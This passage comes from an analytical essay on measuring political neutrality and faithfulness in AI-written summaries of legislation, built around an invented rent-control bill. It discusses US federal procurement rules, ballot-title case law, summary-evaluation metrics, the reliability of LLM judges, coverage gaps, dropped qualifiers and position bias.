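A summary had to meet the standard on all four criteria, so we can learn little about any one of them from the overall pass rate. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, a 41% pass rate on each would produce an overall rate of just under 3% (0.41⁴ ≈ 0.028). The overall rate could also be that low if every summary were objective but 97% were inaccurate, so we can't tell from this test whether the summaries were politically slanted. Another useful comparison would be the pass rate for human analysts' first drafts when reviewers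 don't know who wrote them.

Donfried's testimony leaves the method largely unexplained. First Branch Forecast learned little from it except that CRS had used free versions of popular platforms, and does not name them. FedScoop describes two years of testing, while First Branch Forecast reports that Donfried's written testimony places the testing in fiscal 2024, which ran from October 2023 to September 2024. The results may fairly represent free chatbots of that period, but they are little evidence of what the best current models could do, especially with access to existing law and CRS's own instructions.

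The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, ran a smaller trial in early 2024 that is now mainly of historical interest. It used Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, to summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors scored the model's summaries well below those written by staff.

For now, CRS is exploring how AI could help with separate steps of its analysts' work, such as identifying bills about to reach the floor. Which bills it identifies could matter for neutrality too, because that affects which ones get a summary in time for a vote. Legis1 reports that CRS also plans to spend all of fiscal 2027 comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. The comparison would be much more informative than the first test if CRS named the versions and published a score for each criterion.

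### The federal rules on "ideological neutrality"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. Its stated aim is for the language models that federal agencies buy to produce reliable outputs free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". In December, the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It presents the rules as a way to promote innovation and the use of trustworthy AI. The memorandum covers executive agencies, so it does not bind the Congressional Research Service (CRS).

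The order's first principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

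Under the exception, a landlords' adviser at a federal agency could ask for an account of the rent bill from the landlord's side and receive something like Summary B. The same text would be harder to defend if the adviser had asked for a neutral summary and a hidden instruction from the developer had slanted it.

Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

1. an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
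2. a model, system or data card, which typically describes training, known risks and test scores;
3. resources such as tutorials that help people use the model properly;
4. a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request), content filters, training abroad and the results of bias tests. Vought gives the example of prompt pairs on political topics. In such a paired test, a tester gives a model two inputs that differ only in political direction and compares the outputs. For a summariser, the inputs could be one bill that tightens rent control and another that loosens it by the same amount.

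The requirements apply to every request for bids or order that an agency issues after 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, including a process for their staff to report violations. They should also amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable" before using an option to extend them. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

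Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, supports the goal of nonpartisan AI but doubts that these rules will achieve it. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) argues that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual, which makes a duty of truthfulness hard to enforce. That objection is weaker for summaries than for open questions, because a checker can compare a summary with its source. Hickok's criticism of the evidence vendors provide is stronger. Vendors may test their own models, and the memorandum sets no minimum level of detail for the cards they submit. Bias test results are optional, so an agency could buy a summariser without seeing any.

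Hickok also objects that the rules are lenient on contracts already in force. For example, xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply its chatbot Grok to federal agencies. Hickok's organisation and others had warned the budget office about Grok's outputs, which included claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and doubts about the number of people killed in the Holocaust. Hickok writes that the administration was still expanding its use of Grok as of March 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh". Vendors have little reason to fear the rules if agencies don't apply them to a case like this.

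Some departments have asked for more than the minimum. In May 2026 the Department of Energy told contracting officers, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), to require a plan for testing and reducing bias. AI systems must go through validation, including bias tests, before use, and vendors must support independent checks such as prompt pairs. The department also wants monitoring for drift, or changes in a model's behaviour over time. These requirements answer part of Hickok's criticism, although the letter does not yet cover the contractors that manage and operate the department's sites.

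### Intention or effect

M-26-04 and ballot law differ most on unintended slant. Suppose a model often opens its summaries of rent bills with "price controls" because that phrase was common in its training data. No developer chose the phrase for political reasons, so M-26-04's ban on intentional encoding would not apply. An agency could still argue that the output was not "neutral" or lacked "objectivity", but M-26-04 provides no way to test a summary for either.

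In *Stavros*, the director of Utah's research office swore that the staff had done their best and had not meant to create prejudice. The court believed this but still rejected the office's titles, because it decided to judge the wording itself and not the intent behind it. Sponsors had only nine days to appeal after the titles were sent to them, which was too little time to investigate anyone's motives, so a test of intent would have defeated nearly every challenge. Under the court's approach, even proof of bad intent would not matter if the title was still true and impartial.

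The same reasoning applies even more strongly to language models. Outsiders rarely see the training data or the instructions given to raters, and a slant may not come from any one person, but outsiders can read the summaries. Missouri's phrase "likely to create prejudice" refers to the probable effect on readers. Judges have mostly estimated that effect by reading the ballot title, but researchers can also measure it in experiments.

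Courts can examine titles one at a time because few measures reach the ballot, but Congress has far too many bills for a court to hear arguments about each summary. An agency could run paired bills through a summariser in bulk, as M-26-04 already allows, then ask reviewers from both sides to apply the ballot-law test to a sample. For the rent bills, reviewers would check whether both summaries mention the exemption, whether either describes a side effect instead of the main change, and whether someone who read only the summary would misunderstand what the law does.

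## Faithfulness, and why a true summary can still be slanted

To judge whether a bill summary is fair, a reviewer first has to check that it is true. Computer scientists call a summary faithful if its source supports everything in it, and since the early 2000s they have developed ways to check this automatically. These methods have become good at catching certain errors, but Summaries A and B of the rent bill can both receive perfect scores.

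### Five ways to check a summary

The oldest method still in wide use, ROUGE, counts the short runs of words that a summary shares with a comparison text, which may be the source or an expert's summary. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The rent bill's first provision, "Landlords may raise rents by no more than 5% a year", contains ten pairs. If a summary changes "more" to "less", eight of the ten still match and the sentence scores 0.8, even though it now sets a minimum instead of a maximum. The accurate sentence "Annual rent increases cannot exceed 5%" shares no pairs with the provision and scores zero.

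BERTScore compares words by meaning instead of requiring exact matches, so "increase" can match "raise". A language model turns every token into a vector, and the software finds each token's closest match in the other text. The average over the summary's tokens falls when the summary adds material that isn't in the source, and the average over the source's tokens falls when the summary leaves something out. The final score combines the two averages, but it still depends little on who did what.

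Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, illustrate the problem with an invented debate about office spending. John strongly supports a proposal to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks it a waste of money, and Ringo wants the money to go on pastries. Four summaries of the debate scored as follows:

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
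|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summary | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The legitimate paraphrase scores lowest on both standard measures. A summary that wrongly says John opposes the doughnuts and Paul wants them scores 0.51 higher on ROUGE-2 and 0.10 higher on BERTScore, because it contains all the right words but attaches them to the wrong people.

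The last column shows the scores after a fix that Cunningham and colleagues also use in their study of European Parliament debates. A second model extracts what the summary attributes to each speaker, and BERTScore compares each extract with that speaker's own words. The paraphrase now scores higher than the swap, but only by 0.06, and still far below the faithful summary. A reader could not tell from a score of 0.56 whether the summary had changed the wording or the substance.

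Entailment checks test more directly whether the source implies each summary sentence. A model receives the source as a premise and one summary sentence as a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applies this method to 1,800 AI summaries of clinical trials and defines faithfulness as the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. A good entailment model should reject the swap, since John's speech contradicts the position that the summary gives him. But the model judges each sentence as a whole, even when it contains several claims. Summary A is a single sentence, so if it contained one mistake, the model would either reject the correct parts too or miss the mistake.

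A program can also turn the summary into questions, such as "What may tenants do about unrepaired defects?", answer them from both the summary and the source, and compare the answers. The result depends on how well the models write and answer the questions. Questions based on the summary test whether its statements match the source. To test whether the summary covers the source, the program needs questions based on the source, such as "When does the law expire?"

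Many recent checkers split a summary into single claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own, and check each against the source. A language model often does both the splitting and the checking. Reviewers can then see exactly which claims failed and count them.

### Precision and recall on the rent bill

Claim counts give two measures:

> Precision = claims in the summary that the source supports ÷ all claims in the summary
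>
> Recall = provisions of the source that the summary mentions ÷ all provisions of the source

Precision measures faithfulness, and recall defined this way is plain coverage. Summary A claims that the bill limits rent rises and that tenants may withhold rent over unrepaired defects. Summary B claims that the bill controls rents and that landlords can be fined up to $10,000.

| Summary | Provisions mentioned | Precision | Recall |
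|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 4 | 2/2 = 100% | 2/6 = 33% |
| B | 1 and 5 | 2/2 = 100% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Full list | 1 to 6 | 6/6 = 100% | 6/6 = 100% |

Researchers often combine the two measures into one number called F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A and B both score 0.5. The six provisions make 15 different pairs, and an accurate summary of any pair would get the same scores. One of these summaries would mention only the exemption for newer buildings and the $40 million repair fund, and its readers could think the bill favors landlords. Weighting coverage by what each group finds important might distinguish these summaries.

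The table treats "protects tenants" as wording, not as a claim. A stricter checker might count it as a claim and then reject it as a forecast, which would lower A's precision to 67%. B's would stay at 100%, because "price controls" is accurate in the economic sense. The stricter check would therefore penalise only one side's loaded phrase.

### How faithful current models are

Models add unsupported material even when they are given the document. Since 2023, the AI company Vectara has tested this by having models summarise articles and running a detector on the summaries (*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, 2025). *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports figures from Vectara's leaderboard for 22 October 2026. Hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% among the latest models from four leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. GPT-4.1,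 released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures don't necessarily mean that newer models make more errors per claim. If every claim had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 5% of five-claim summaries would contain an error, but so would about 18% of twenty-claim summaries. A model can therefore lower the share of its summaries that contain an error by making fewer claims.

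News-style articles are also easier to summarize than law. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on texts that included EU legislation. The raters did not know who or what had written each summary. On a subset of 24 legal documents, one in each official EU language, they scored the official summaries 0.38 points higher than the models' average for faithfulness and 0.45 higher for informativeness, on a five-point scale. The models scored slightly higher on coherence and conciseness. Crowd workers also wrote new summaries of the same documents without AI, with up to two hours for each, and these scored 0.44 points higher than the models' for faithfulness. The subset is small and labs have released newer models since the spring, but the Vectara figures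 are a reason not to assume that those models have closed the gap.

Liu and colleagues also argue that checking a summary only against its source is unfair to human writers, who often add true background. This is a serious problem for bill summaries that explain how the law would change. If an analyst correctly wrote that a bill lowers the cap on rent increases from 7% to 5%, a checker that has only the bill would flag the 7% as invented.

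Plain-English explanations can fail in the same way. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) describes a New York court decision that cites section 600(2)(a) of the state's traffic law without saying what the section covers. The paper's benchmark labels a claim unsupported because it describes the offence as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, even though that is what the section covers. That label is right for a lawyer checking a citation, but a bill summary exists largely to translate section numbers into words. For legislation, the "source" in the definition of faithfulness should include the laws the bill amends.

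Some of the best evidence on whether AI summaries invent or omit more comes from court cases. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise 100 American civil rights cases, most filed in 2025. They compared the results with experts' summaries on a 26-item checklist that included the filing date, the parties and any settlement. The top scorer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%. Ten of the 12 models had precision at least ten points higher than recall, so they left out more than they made up. True details that the expert had omitted also lowered a model's precision, so Gemini's score does not mean that a third of its details were false. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's may cope better with long case files.

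*Thomson* (2026) also tests models on bills themselves, scoring summaries of 3,269 federal and 1,237 Californian bills from BillSum, an established collection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marks each summary for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and hallucination. Summaries A and B would probably get much the same marks on all five.

### How far to trust the checkers

Many of the figures above depend on an LLM judge, a model that grades another model's work, so the judge's error rate matters.

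The LLM-AggreFact benchmark contains 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so guessing gets 50%. The best systems reach about 79.5%. One is GauntletScore, a commercial checker that has models from different providers check each part of a claim and accepts a contradiction only when two agree. Hobbs and Hinson, who tested it, work for the company that makes it, though they finalized the system and the test plan before the final run. Two of its component models, used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones.

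Suppose a ministry ran one of these models over 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong. At those rates, the model would flag about 34 of the wrong claims and about 105 of the 950 correct ones, so about three in four of its warnings would be false alarms.

Models can do much better when checking legal claims. Demir and Canbaz gave seven models 3,396 claims about New York court decisions, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 97% of them correctly. It may have had an advantage because it helped to build the test, but Kimi K2 still reached 95%. Together, the seven models wrongly accepted as supported 15.4% of the claims that a decision did not mention, compared with 4.3% of the claims that it contradicted. The hardest contradictions to catch attributed the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or a dissenting judge's view to the majority.

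LLM judges agree only moderately with human experts. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges' scores for factual consistency agreed with the median expert's at 0.64 and 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compares several judges with a human annotator and finds that they disagree on 10% to 29% of sentences, depending on the judge and the material. Four legal experts reviewed 50 AI-written appeal judgments for *AppellateGen* (2026), and the LLM judge's scores correlated well with theirs on the verdict (0.77) but much less on the facts (0.45).

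Older judges did worse. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Llama 3.1 had a balanced accuracy of 59% from a single run, not far above guessing, and a majority vote over three runs raised it only to 61%. Current judges are useful for comparing models over many summaries and for choosing which claims a person should check, but they are not reliable enough to certify a single summary of a bill.

LLM judges are worse at noticing missing facts than added or altered ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on accurate notes of medical consultations and on copies with a fact removed, added or altered. A judge succeeded if it scored the flawed copy lower than the accurate note, so guessing would succeed half the time. The judges succeeded 79% to 94% of the time on added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% on removed ones. People may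 not share this weakness, since an earlier study cited by Fox and colleagues found that doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

Rewording the judge's instructions or taking votes hardly helped. Having the model list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped more. The more sensitive version of this method caught 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. A checker could list a bill's provisions in the same way, although the method still missed most omissions in this experiment.

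*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests for omissions, which leave no text in the summary to check, by editing the source. For the rent bill, one would change the expiry from four years to six and have a model calculate how likely the same summary would be under each version. The edit should lower the summary's probability if it mentions the four years, and make little difference if it leaves out the expiry date. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method ranked the summary with an omission above the one without it 76% to 83% of the time. That fell to around 60% after a correction for the effect of harmless rewording. The method also requires someone to decide which facts to test.

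### Is faithfulness enough?

A government could reasonably require only that summaries be faithful. Tenants and landlords who disagree about everything else can agree that the bill says 5%, because either can open it and check. Checking faithfulness doesn't require anyone to rank the provisions or decide which groups count as sides. A standard for balance gives power to whoever sets it, and a minister could use that power to get more favorable summaries of the government's own bills. Models also still make enough factual errors to keep an agency's checkers busy.

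But training a model only for precision would reward it for saying little. "The bill concerns housing" is perfectly faithful, and "limits rent rises" is safer than "limits rent rises to 5% a year" because a vague claim is harder to get wrong. An official who wanted to help one side could also pick A or B and point to its perfect score.

Faithfulness can also be politically controversial. When a bill uses loaded terms, such as "rent gouging", the most faithful summary uses the sponsors' wording. Missouri's phrase "ban human cloning" was faithful in that sense, but its opponents still thought it would mislead voters.

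Faithfulness therefore works better as a minimum than as the whole standard. Checking for errors first makes sense, because a false summary is unacceptable however balanced it is. But the results from court cases and medical notes suggest that a government that checked only for errors would miss a large share of the problems.

### When an omission makes a summary false

Someone who thinks faithfulness is a sufficient test could reply that the worst omissions already fail it. The sentence "Landlords may raise rents by no more than 5% a year" repeats the bill's first provision word for word, so a checker that looks up only that provision will pass it. But most readers will assume that it applies to all landlords. Read that way, the sentence is false, because the second provision exempts buildings less than 15 years old. A checker that compares the sentence with the whole bill should therefore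 reject it. Utah's Supreme Court took a similar view when it objected to a ballot title that mentioned "specified exceptions" without listing them.

One way to separate misleading omissions from ordinary ones is to give people only the summary and ask them about the bill. If they say that the cap applies to a ten-year-old building, they have learned something false, so the omission counts as unfaithful. Someone who doesn't know whether the bill pays for repairs is only missing information, so that omission is a matter of coverage. Leaving out the expiry date would probably mislead readers, because people tend to assume that a law lasts until someone repeals it.

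An omission is more likely to mislead when the summary looks complete. Readers of a numbered list of five provisions may well conclude that there is no sixth, but they know that a single sentence leaves something out.

*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) includes one kind of misleading omission in its measure of faithfulness. The method maps the arguments for and against each proposal and gives the proposal a strength between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5, rises with support and falls with opposition. Balance-consistency is the share of proposals whose strength is on the same side of 0.5 in the summary as in the debate.

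In their invented example, six arguments concern two proposals. A summary with four of the arguments scores only 0.5 because it omits both attacks on an unpopular proposal, making that proposal look popular, while a summary with three arguments scores 1. The method requires deciding which statements support or attack which others, and experts in EU politics agreed on only 77% of the pairs they classified. But it does catch a summary that misrepresents a debate without saying anything false.

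The reader test is the better guide for summaries of a bill, because a bill has no balance of speakers to preserve. To pass it, the writers of A and B would have to add the 5% figure, the exemption and the expiry date, which would improve both summaries. No reader would then hold a false belief about the cap, but A would still mention tenants' new right and leave out the fines, while B would do the reverse.

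## Selection and omission

Media researchers use the terms selection bias and gatekeeping bias for the kind of slant that would remain in Summaries A and B even if nothing in them misled anyone. It arises when editors' choices about which stories to run or drop favour one side. This is separate from slant in tone, so a newspaper can publish only neutrally worded stories and still be biased.

Selection bias in news is hard to prove because outsiders have no list of the stories that editors could have run. Suppose a newspaper publishes eight stories about scandals in one party and two about scandals in the other. Its editors may have buried stories about the second party, or the first party may have had more scandals. Counting the published stories can't show which explanation is right, so researchers need an outside record of what editors could have covered, such as every opinion poll released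 in a given month.

### Counting what could have gone in

With a bill, the source is the record. Four of the rent bill's six provisions are missing from A, and anyone can name them.

The count still depends on where one provision ends and the next begins. If the drafters had set separate fines for a first, second and third offence, the bill would have eight provisions instead of six. B, which mentions the fines in general, could be credited with four of the eight, or 50%, while A would have two, or 25%, even though neither summary has changed and the bill has barely changed. A sensible precaution is to have two people divide the bill independently and compare their lists before anyone looks at a summary. For a bill that amends older law, they would also need the older law.

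A more serious fault is that a plain count treats the rent cap and the repair fund as equally important. Weights can correct this. Suppose two panels, one of people who think about the bill mainly as tenants and the other mainly as landlords, each divide 100 points among the provisions according to how much a reader needs to know about them.

| Provision | Tenant panel | Landlord panel |
|---|---|---|
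| 1. Rent cap of 5% | 35 | 30 |
| 2. Exemption for newer buildings | 10 | 15 |
| 3. Repair fund | 5 | 10 |
| 4. Right to withhold rent | 30 | 10 |
| 5. Fines | 10 | 30 |
| 6. Expiry after four years | 10 | 5 |

These weights give two measures:

> Weighted coverage = the sum of one panel's points for the provisions that the summary mentions
>
> Coverage gap = the difference between the two panels' weighted coverage

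Summary A mentions provisions 1 and 4, so its coverage is 35 + 30 = 65 for tenants and 30 + 10 = 40 for landlords, a gap of 25 points in the tenants' favour. Summary B mentions provisions 1 and 5, so its coverage is 45 for tenants and 60 for landlords, a gap of 15 points in the landlords' favour. Precision, recall and F1 were identical for A and B, so the coverage gap is the first of these measures to show that the summaries favour opposite sides.

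A gap of 25 is hard to interpret without knowing the largest possible gap. The worst summary for landlords would mention all the provisions to which tenants gave more points than landlords did (1, 4 and 6) and no others. It would cover 75 points for tenants and 45 for landlords, a gap of 30. Summary A is therefore close to the most lopsided summary that these panels' weights allow. If the panels agreed closely enough about a bill, even a deliberately biased selection of provisions could not produce a gap of 25.

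The measure also needs a rule for partial mentions. Both A and B refer to the cap without giving the 5% figure. If a checker gave half credit for that, A would cover 47.5 and 25, a gap of 22.5, and B would cover 27.5 and 45, a gap of 17.5. The two summaries would then look more equally slanted than before. Anyone who publishes a coverage gap should say what counted as a mention.

### Why equal coverage is a poor target

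If a gap is bad, a developer might train a model to eliminate it. Such a model could produce the following summaries, shown with A and B for comparison.

| Provisions mentioned | Tenant coverage | Landlord coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap and right to withhold rent (A) | 65 | 40 | 25 |
| Cap and fines (B) | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Cap and exemption | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Repair fund and expiry | 15 | 15 | 0 |
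| Cap, right to withhold rent and fines | 75 | 70 | 5 |

The summary with the cap and the exemption has a coverage score of 45 for both tenants and landlords, so there is no gap between them. B also scores 45 for tenants, but it scores 60 for landlords. Replacing B with the balanced summary would give landlords less information and tenants no more. The summary with the repair fund and the expiry date is also balanced, but it doesn't mention that the bill limits rents.

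Five of the 15 possible pairs of provisions have a gap of zero, but for each of those five, either A or B is at least as good for both panels and better for at least one. A and B are the only pairs that no other pair beats in this way. The rule that Stray and colleagues use for approval ratings would discard the other 13 pairs and then select B, because its gap is smaller than A's. B's gap is still not zero, so some slant remains even with the best available choice.

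Lengthening the summary helps far more than balancing its contents better. With room for a third provision, it can mention the cap, the right to withhold rent and the fines, which raises coverage to 75 for tenants and 70 for landlords. Each group is covered better than it was by the summary written for its own side. If a two-provision limit forces the writer to choose between the groups and a third provision removes the conflict, it makes sense to raise the limit.

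The weights are a weak point. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a scoring scheme for AI laws and interviewed 24 experts about it. The experts found its percentage weights too abstract to criticise as numbers, but they could say whether an item belonged on the list or seemed to have the wrong priority. Panels of tenants and landlords would probably have the same trouble with weights. An easier question is "If the summary had room for only one of these two provisions, which should it be?" Researchers can estimate weights from many such choices.

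Small errors in the weights affect some conclusions more than others. If the landlord panel moved five points from the fines to the cap, the summary with the cap and the exemption would no longer have a gap of zero, but A would still lean towards tenants by 20 points and B towards landlords by 15. An auditor could reasonably act on gaps of that size but should ignore a gap of three or four.

Panels can also manipulate the scores. A landlords' association that knew how the scores worked could put all 100 points on the fines, so that any summary that left out the fines would score zero. Random samples of tenants and landlords would be harder to coordinate than representatives of their associations.

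### The qualifiers that models drop

Language models tend to drop qualifiers, the words that limit how far a claim applies, and this is one of their better-documented patterns of omission. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. The sources were 200 abstracts, half of them from medical journals, and 100 full medical articles.

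They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

- A statement about the people in a study becomes a statement about a whole category of people, with no number or limit.
- A result in the past tense becomes a fact in the present tense.
- A description of a result becomes advice about what to do.

One source concluded that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. It also reported no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of an effect on body mass index.

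Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of these three kinds. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of those abstracts contained at least one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
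| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in three of these four models and, across the whole experiment, nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may itself prompt it, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks less likely words, helped. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

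Experts had already summarised the full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, which allowed a comparison between the models and people. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions, so shortening a text does not have to remove its qualifiers. For the models tested on these articles, the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were almost five times as high as for the experts.

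The most common of these changes was from a limited group to a whole category, which alters the meaning. Some of the others are harmless. For example, writing that coffee "does not" increase a type of irregular heartbeat, instead of "did not", counts as a broader claim, but many readers would take the two to mean the same. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its rates don't describe current models. Still, most of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones, which is a reason not to assume that newer models drop fewer qualifiers.

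The dulaglutide summary left out details that have close equivalents in the rent bill. The 5% figure is like the dose, the law's four-year duration is like the 26 weeks, and the exemption for newer buildings is like the limits on which patients the result covered. A model that left out the same kinds of detail would write only that the bill "limits rent rises".

AI summaries could leave out limits more or less often in law than in science. A scientific abstract usually puts the limit in the same sentence as the claim, whereas a bill may put an exemption forty pages after the rule it limits. But drafters mark exceptions with a few standard words and phrases, such as "except", "unless" and "does not apply to", so a program can search a bill for them before the model writes anything, and then check whether each exception reached the summary.

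A test for legislation could follow the same design. Researchers would collect bills with known exemptions, conditions and expiry dates, and have several models and some human analysts summarise them. They would report separately how often the summaries omit each kind of limit, because the consequences differ. A reader who doesn't know about an exemption may obey a rule that doesn't apply to them, while one who doesn't know about a condition may count on a benefit they can't get.

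The coverage gap would not show omitted qualifiers in the rent bill. A summary that mentions everything except the exemption and the expiry date covers 80 points for tenants and 80 for landlords, so the gap is zero. But readers would think that the cap applies to every building and lasts indefinitely. An agency therefore needs to check qualifiers separately, even when a summary's coverage is high and balanced.

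Dropping qualifiers can also help one side without anyone intending it. Leaving out a regulation's exemptions makes it look more burdensome than it is, which helps its opponents, while leaving out the conditions on a benefit makes it look more generous, which helps its sponsor. Because which side benefits depends on the bill, an average over many bills could show no bias even if individual summaries misled readers in both directions.

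### Content in the middle

Whether a provision appears in the summary may also depend on its position in the bill. "Lost in the Middle", an early paper on this effect, found that models given a long text used its beginning and end more than its middle.

*Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) defines position bias in summaries as the tendency to draw unfairly on some parts of a text over others. It tested models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on news stories and Reddit posts. It did not test them on legal documents, but it suggests that a model with little training on a difficult kind of text might default to favouring certain sections.

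*On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) assembled 225 long texts, including 50 government reports averaging about 13,300 words, to test how models use the middle of a text. The position bias was stronger in versions of Llama 2 trained only to predict text than in versions also trained to follow instructions. That suggests that models pick up the bias from the texts they first train on. News stories, for example, put the main facts at the top, so training on millions of them could lead a model to favor the top of other documents too.

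Many American bills open with a title, then a list of findings about the problem and a statement of purposes, then definitions. The rules come later, with penalties and the expiry date often near the end. A model that favoured the opening would take more from the findings and purposes, where the sponsors argue for the bill. This could tilt its summaries towards the sponsors' view, even though a preference for opening text is not itself political.

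Later research has made the evidence less clear. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) examines model summaries of 2,773 conversations in English and French, from customer service calls to city council meetings. Its software turns each sentence of the conversation and summary into a vector, then finds the summary sentence closest to each conversation sentence. It marks conversation sentences with unusually weak matches as skipped and computes whether they lie mostly towards the start or the end of the conversation.

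The ten main models had bias scores between 1.34 and 1.62 on short English conversations, which averaged 667 tokens. On those averaging about 20,500 tokens, every model scored 0.03, and the direction of the bias was split almost evenly between start and end. Position bias thus seems to disappear in long texts, contrary to what the phrase "lost in the middle" implies.

The models' low scores on long texts are partly a product of the formula, because the score shrinks with length even when the bias is extreme. Sun and colleagues also scored artificial summaries that they had deliberately made lopsided, including some copied only from the first 35% of each conversation. These scored 1.55 on short conversations but only 0.09 on long ones. The models still looked better than the lopsided summaries, which leaned the expected way in 81% of the long conversations.

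The other reason, which matters more for bills, is that *PoSum-Bench* can detect a preference for the start or the end of a text but not neglect of the middle. Its formula subtracts a score for the end from a score for the start, so a summary that used both ends equally and skipped the whole middle would get a result near zero. A summary that used only the middle would too, and Sun and colleagues' artificial summaries of that kind did come out as leaning neither way. Sun and colleagues also warn that models may look balanced on long conversations only because they cover so little of them. The ten models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and the models behind commercial tools are generally much larger.

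*Not Lost After All* (Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2025) disputes the common claims that models neglect the middle of a document, because earlier studies relied heavily on matching short runs of words to trace a summary back to its source. This method is weak for legislation. The word "rent" may occur in every section of a housing bill, so a match reveals little about which section the summarizer used. The method also misses paraphrase, as ROUGE does, so a section that the summarizer reworded could look neglected. Rahimi and colleagues instead use a model that reads a summary passage and a source passage together and judges how well they correspond.

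Findings on whether current models skip the middle of a long document seem to depend on its length and type, and on how researchers trace the content, so neither result can be assumed for a particular bill. An agency can avoid most of this dispute by testing its own summariser on its own bills.

### Shuffling a bill

Looking at which sections reach the summary isn't enough, because drafters often put the main rule ahead of the details. A model that chose purely by importance would then appear to favour early sections. To separate position from importance, a tester can move the sections around:

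1. Summarise the bill several times in its original order, to see how much the summaries vary anyway.
2. Put the sections in a new order and summarise the bill again with the same prompt.
3. Repeat this until each section has stood near the start, in the middle and near the end many times.
4. For each provision, work out how often it reached the summary from each position.

Suppose the repair fund is one section of a much longer housing bill. It appears in 18 of 20 summaries when it is in the first third of the bill, 8 of 20 when it is in the middle third and 15 of 20 when it is in the last. The fund's content is the same each time, so the drop in the middle is a position effect. With only 20 summaries for each position, a smaller difference of 10 or even 20 percentage points could easily be chance.

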